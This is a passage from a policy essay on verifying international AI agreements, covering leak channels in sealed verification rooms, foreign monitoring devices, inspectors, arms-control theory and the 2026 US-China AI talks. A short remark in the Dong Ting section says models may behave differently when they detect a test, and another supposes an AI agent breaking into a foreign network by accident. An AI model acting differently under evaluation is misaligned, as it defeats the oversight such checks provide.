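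A monthly energy total reveals much less, but it is also weaker evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that a meter can't determine a hidden job's number format or data, both of which affect how much energy its calculations take. A better option is to analyse detailed readings inside the sealed room and release only the verdict. Similarly, the sensors Cankaya would use to detect radio or sound signals from the servers would send the verifier only an alarm.

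The time a check takes can also hint at a model's size, because larger models usually take longer to test. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this into the prototype. Pooling many results into one report would hide more. But a thousand H100s can finish a training run at the draft treaty's cap in about a month, so a quarterly report could arrive two months after a forbidden model was ready.

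The sealed room creates a less obvious channel for leaks, because the verifier's computer can block a verdict by deliberately giving a wrong result. Cankaya counts each such fault as a leak of one bit. The leak could be larger if the verifier can see which check failed, because a single fault among 3,000 checks could stand for any of 3,000 prearranged messages, which is between 11 and 12 bits. If the room reported only the day's total number of faults, one fault would carry about one bit. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate if it is exceeded.

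These small amounts matter because the verifier's computers in the sealed room handle the prover's weights and customer data. Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could have consequences, whereas a slow leak to the prover could be tolerable in the rest of the data centre. For example, repeating the prover's work in the room requires knowing exactly which software versions the prover uses. Five bits could identify one version out of 32, and a hacker could then look up its known flaws.

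### Foreign devices in the building

Baker and colleagues warn that a network tap or power sensor could have hidden functions for spying or sabotage. A bugged tap could threaten all four kinds of secret, because it handles weights and training data directly and its signals could reveal when the site is busy. A verifier that could send one message to thousands of taps might disrupt a whole data centre at once, so Baker and colleagues would keep the devices off the internet.

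Cankaya proposes several barriers between these devices and the outside world:

- The verifier's requests enter through a one-way optical link. The outer end has a laser but no receiver, and the inner end has a receiver but no laser.
- Hashes and verdicts leave through a relay that the prover built. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. It can also send the data in batches or at random times.
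- A copy of the relay's output goes back to the verifier's device, which checks that the prover has not changed anything.

This protects the official connection, but a bug could still leak data through radio waves, sound or the power supply. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) covers ways to block such signals, mainly to stop a prover from bypassing the taps. Blocking a verifier's bug is harder because a much smaller leak can do damage. Cankaya's sealed room may need only three server racks, so guards can protect it far more carefully than a whole data centre. But a country with fifty monitored data centres would need fifty such rooms, and each would be another possible point of failure.

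Taps between individual chips add another risk. According to Baker and colleagues, they work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the prover shares the key. Either option would weaken the prover's defences against other spies and criminals as well as the verifier. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce the problem because the verifier's computers no longer need to process the prover's data. But the proposal for training proofs still uses taps on the links between machines, and in its most secure version the verifier owns the taps.

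### The people who install and repair it

People who install the taps learn how the machines connect, where the power enters and which rooms matter most. This may reveal something about training methods, since developers arrange their clusters to suit the way they train. It would also help someone plan an attack. Baker and colleagues suggest deterrence and physical shielding against military attacks, but neither would do much to stop a saboteur who knew the layout.

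Visits could also be frequent. AI chips often fail, and Harack and colleagues say that an inspector might have to watch each replacement to make sure nobody adds a secret connection. If 2% of the chips in a data centre with 100,000 chips failed each year, there would be five or six replacements a day, so inspectors would effectively work there permanently. The operator could reduce the number of visits by leaving dead chips in place, provided it could prove they were off, and replacing several at once, but this would leave some computing capacity unused.

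Baker and colleagues recommend that the prover's staff accompany inspectors at all times, as in nuclear arms control. Cankaya adds that inspection teams should include people of different backgrounds who watch each other. These measures make it harder to plant a device or photograph a screen, but an engineer on the inspection team will still remember the room's layout. Inspectors from a neutral country might be easier to accept, although the prover would then have to worry about that country's security too.

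### What a rival could still learn

With all of these measures in place, the remaining leaks would differ for each kind of secret:

| Secret | What a rival could still learn | Who would mind most |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Almost nothing, unless a device or key fails | Developers, for whom one failure could cost the whole model |
| Training methods | The approximate size of the model and whatever the agreed questions cover | Companies that rely on an unusual technique |
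| Capability level | Whether each model is above or below the threshold, and when that changed | States that are bluffing about their strength or hiding it |
| Facilities | The layout of inspected sites and their approximate computing capacity | Armed forces with sites that rivals don't know about |

A commercial developer could probably accept most of this, since large data centres are already visible and companies often publish test scores to attract customers. A government would have more reason to worry about capability verdicts. If there is only one threshold, a verdict doesn't show how far below it a state is, so a weak state can still bluff to some extent. But a state that crosses the threshold can't hide that fact, because the treaty exists to detect it.

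Security agencies would probably object most to the foreign devices and inspectors. Negotiators can count how many bits a list of verdicts could carry and bargain over the number, but they can't count how much a hidden transmitter could send or an engineer could remember. A cautious agency would therefore have to assume that each reveals as much as it possibly could.

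## Whether secrecy is what holds states back

The sixth condition is that fear of disclosure is what prevents an agreement, since better privacy can make one possible only in that case. Governments have often refused inspections to protect real secrets, but they have also refused limits they simply did not want, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which reason applies.

### Why arms control is rare

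In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals run expensive arms races when both could hold back and keep the same balance of power for less money. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat, is incomplete, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

Their own explanation is that such inspectors would learn too much. Access that shows a state is complying may also show its rival where to attack or which weapons are weak. A rival that learns enough may do better by breaking the agreement and using the information. The inspected state foresees this and refuses. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to reassure one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

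The severity of this problem depends on what the parties want to limit and which other secrets inspections could expose. Between the world wars, spies could easily see whether a country was building a battleship, so the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. Limits on air forces would have required inspectors, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain objected. Its Admiralty warned in 1932 that some war stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which an inspection would have revealed. AI chips are more like aircraft than battleships, because the same chips have civilian and military uses.

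Coe and Vaynman also examine the Cold War and the inspections in Iraq. By their count, the arms races in these three settings make up almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. The cases show that secrecy can block agreements between very different countries, but Coe and Vaynman study too few negotiations closely to establish how often it was the main obstacle.

### How much better privacy can change

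A simplified version of the paper's model shows when privacy tools help. Suppose a state is considering a secret weapons project that costs k and has a probability λ of succeeding within a year. Success would be worth G. Keeping the agreement is worth R, which the state loses if the project succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if monitoring detects the unfinished project, which has a probability p. Cheating does not pay if:

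(λ + p(1 − λ)) × R ≥ λG − k

With a 20% chance of success, a cost of 1, a gain of 35 and an agreement worth 10, the left side is 2 + 8p and the right side is 6. Monitoring must therefore have at least a 50% chance of detecting the project.

Suppose the inspecting state gains 4 by keeping the agreement, and what it learns from monitoring is worth 10p, where p is the detection rate, since closer monitoring reveals more. If the detection rate is above 40%, it would gain more by using the information and abandoning the agreement. The inspecting state needs a rate of at least 50%, but the inspected state can safely allow only 40%, so they fail to agree even though both would benefit from an agreement.

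If privacy tools halved the value of what leaks at every level of monitoring, the safe limit would double to 80%. Any level from 50% to 80% would then suit both sides. But the same tools would fail if other numbers changed:

| Situation | Detection needed | Detection the inspected state can safely allow | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inspections | 50% | 40% | No |
| Privacy tools halve the leak | 50% | 80% | Yes |
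| Same tools, but they can detect at most 45% of violations | 50% | 80% | No |
| Same tools, but a successful violation is worth 51 | 90% | 80% | No |
| Same tools, but the inspecting state gains only 2 from the agreement | 50% | 40% | No |

In the 45% case, proofs and logs cover declared data centres well, but the state can use hidden ones. To reach 50%, inspectors would have to search places such as military bases, where a small increase in detection might expose many more secrets.

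The model may also understate how much monitoring AI needs. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state with a new weapon will soon reveal it to gain bargaining power. But a state might prefer to hide a powerful AI model and use it for cyberattacks. Success would then no longer reveal the cheating, so the detection rate needed in the example would rise from 50% to 60%. They also note that frequent false alarms make agreements harder to sustain, because a compliant state may still be punished. Chip faults that look like cheating could have this effect.

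A more basic difference is that weapons mostly cost money, while AI also earns it. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman consider a ban on all motor vehicles between the world wars, which would have made limits on armies easier to check. They note that such a ban would fail if vehicles were too valuable to the civilian economy, a possibility their model does not cover. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to curb costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. A leading state that thinks it would lose more than it gains from limits on AI will refuse them, even if verification is perfect and reveals no secrets.

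### Three ways to read a refusal

A state that refuses inspections on grounds of secrecy may be sincere, and may be willing to sign a treaty once its secrets are safe. Harack's argument for private computation in Lawfare depends on states being in this position. Britain may have been in this position in 1932. A device that reported only that British stocks were below the treaty limit would have confirmed compliance without revealing how far below they were.

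The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles, is the best precedent for this reading. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either. The United States later suggested inspecting only one production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but considered the risk acceptable.

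The sensor was probably not the only reason for the change. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the two rounds of talks. The Soviet leadership also concluded that its military opposed inspections largely to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Some Soviet officials had therefore made the objection sincerely, while others had used it as a cover.

A state may instead be sincere but distrust its rival so much that no proof can reassure it. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons. The CIA infiltrated some inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Most of the visits Iraq obstructed were to places tied to Saddam's personal security, such as his palaces. Cryptography could not have solved this problem, because Saddam feared the people who would enter the buildings.

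The same applies to equipment. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state, but the state thinks there is a 10% chance that a foreign monitoring device has a back door that would cause a loss of 200. The expected loss is 20, which is more than the agreement is worth, so the state refuses even if the cryptography is flawless. It would accept only if it thought the chance was below 5%. That estimate depends on who built the device and who has had access to it. At least officially, China's questions about the H20 chip were about this kind of risk.

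Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the conflict between transparency and security, the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war. This is doubtful, since the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam, and better inspections might not have changed that. But the case shows that it can be dangerous to assume a state that refuses inspectors must be cheating.

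Finally, a government that does not want limits, for example because it expects to win a race, may say that it is protecting trade secrets. Privacy tools would then remove its excuse without changing its decision. The nuclear warhead detectors that no treaty has used show that technical progress alone does not make states want limits.

### What would tell them apart

The most direct test is to offer the state something that removes its stated objection and see how it responds:

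| Offer | If secrecy is the real obstacle | If distrust is the obstacle | If secrecy is a cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit that satellites and chip sales records can check without inspections | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| A well-tested foreign device that reveals only a yes or no | Accepts | Refuses | Finds another objection |
| A similar device that the state builds and guards itself | Accepts | Accepts | Finds another objection |

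A single refusal would prove little, because a state may dislike a particular limit for other reasons. It may also be hard to tell whether a state really distrusts the hardware or is using secrecy as an excuse. Researchers regularly find new attacks on secure chips, so a suspicious state can keep raising new objections in good faith. Its objections would be more convincing if it named a specific flaw and said what repair it would accept.

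Accepting an offer isn't always strong evidence either, because a government with no interest in limits could join a trial on public models to appear cooperative. Stronger evidence would be a government letting its engineers and those of a rival attack the same device and publish the results, or accepting checks on a real commercial data centre.

A secrecy objection is also probably a pretext if the state called for limits while it was behind in the AI race and raised the objection only after it took the lead.

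The best evidence of why a state resists verification is usually internal, and it often appears too late to help negotiators. Historians know why Saddam Hussein resisted inspections partly because Iraqi officials recorded their meetings and the tapes were later captured. Negotiators have to judge a rival's motives without such records, although intelligence agencies may give them some idea.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

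Official talks on AI started slowly. After President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first made no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two countries held their first round of talks in September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

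Trump played down the talks when Xi visited Washington later that month. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China agreed. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), published the same day, reports that the two governments were privately discussing safeguards.

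At the end of the visit, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due in November. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The official sentences that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes mention neither limits on AI development nor verification. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the summit as useful but without major breakthroughs.

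An incident channel can work without verification because each side chooses what to report. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick call might stop China from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. But China would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address safety risks together and keep AI under human control. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no way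 to verify this agreement and no result from the round of dialogue planned for that month.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) suggests that the leaders went further. This is weak evidence of a broader deal, because it fits poorly with Trump's public opposition to rules and because Bessent described only the military agreement.

The military agreement would be very hard to verify. A log could show that an officer pressed a button to approve an attack, but not whether the officer had considered the AI's advice or approved it automatically. The log would also have to run on military command systems, which are among a state's most secret computers, so checking would be especially intrusive.

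Meanwhile, relations over AI chips were getting worse. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also mentions the resignation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Such events make it harder to persuade either side that the other's equipment is safe.

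The public record therefore gives little support to the idea that secrecy is currently preventing an agreement. Trump said openly that he did not want new rules, so he had no need to object to inspections. Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The private talks suggest that some American officials are more interested in safeguards, but a dialogue about risks is far from a negotiation over limits.

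China's position is harder to judge. Its leaders call for cooperation on safety, which requires them to give up little while the United States is ahead, since limits would mainly slow the country in the lead. Their statements do not show how they would respond if foreign inspectors asked to count the chips at a Chinese military base.

### Dong Ting's case for cryptographic evidence

Chinese scholars have made more specific proposals. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University says governments are wrong to wait for trust before they cooperate. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and other countries to develop verification together now, so that their governments need less trust later. Independent testers would check whether models can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. After release, tamper-evident records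 would show which model had run, which tools it had used and what it had done.

Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true for a finished model's answers, but not yet for a full frontier training run. Dong also cites Cold War arms control as a precedent for reaching agreements without first establishing trust. But Coe and Vaynman show that most of those agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. The precedent is therefore weaker for AI, where verification would need more cooperation.

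Privacy tools would not answer another Chinese objection that Dong reports. American institutions largely write the standards for frontier AI, and American companies decide who gets access to their most powerful models. From Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system based on those companies' closed models can't be separated from the companies' interests. Even a perfect proof that a model passed an American test would not convince China that the test was fair. Both countries would have to help choose the questions and the pass mark. On the American side, Dong acknowledges that even a sincere safety pledge offers little reassurance without outside checks.

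According to the article, the two sides would still argue about where to draw red lines and where test data should come from. Models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, so Dong wants continuous checks that both countries design together. Dong is an academic, so the article does not establish what the Chinese government would accept.

### American proposals and a joint paper

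Some American experts start from a similar view of trust. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests the smaller step of sharing selected information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities. The countries could do this without verifying each other's work, but it would not limit what either side builds.

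American and Chinese negotiators might also want different amounts of access. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside. During the Cold War, the United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it favoured inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. Something similar could happen with AI. China can learn a lot about American companies from journalists, court cases and financial reports, so the United States would probably ask for more access in China than China would need in return.

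In their joint US–China paper of 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, these appear to rely respectively on checks by people, cryptographic evidence, and monitoring of chips and data centres.

Combining methods could make up for gaps in each. In the earlier example, monitoring had to detect at least 50% of violations. Two independent methods that each detected 40% would together detect 64%, because 36% of violations would escape both. However, the secrets they leak could also add up, so combining them would help most if each method covered something that the other could check only by exposing more secrets.

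The joint paper says the methods vary in maturity and calls for more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry before anyone can identify arrangements that both countries would accept. It also considers how to organise research on verification that both sides can trust. The paper is evidence that experts from both countries can agree on a research agenda, but neither government has to follow it.

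### Tools or political will first

Supporters of verification research argue that governments need tested tools before they can negotiate seriously. Cankaya expects the rules that China and the United States discuss to depend largely on whether anyone can verify them. Harack and colleagues argue that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on verification. The American think tank IFP wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI. It presents this as a way to preserve governments' option to act later.

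The Cold War offers some support. According to Coe and Vaynman, talks on freezing nuclear arsenals failed in 1964, but similar talks later led to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement. They attribute this success mainly to better satellites, which allowed each side to monitor the other without inspections.

The opposing view is that technology matters only once governments want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, which is about nuclear weapons, argues that both sides must first be open to an agreement in principle. Even then, each side has to balance the shared benefits of cooperation against its wish to do as well as possible for itself. The 1987 missile treaty fits this view better, because the negotiators worked out its limited inspections during the second round of talks, when both leaders had become more willing to compromise.

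Both arguments are partly right, and which one matters more depends on how long a tool takes to build. Guarded test rooms or simple network taps might take months, so governments could wait for political will before building them. New AI chips would take years, so work on them would have to start before that will exists.

Political will could also appear suddenly, for example after a serious AI accident. Negotiators would then have to choose rules that existing tools could verify, or accept much more intrusive inspections. Preparing in advance is relatively cheap. The lowest expert estimate the UN Scientific Advisory Board heard for verification hardware was tens of millions of dollars, which is less than the cost of training one large model.

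A reluctant government could use unfinished technology as a reason to postpone talks, just as it could use secrecy. To avoid this, the two countries could begin with rules that need little monitoring while their engineers jointly test more demanding methods. These tests would also show whether the governments are willing to cooperate when their own secrets are not at stake. If a government refused to test a device on a public model in a neutral laboratory, it could not easily claim that it was protecting its own model weights.
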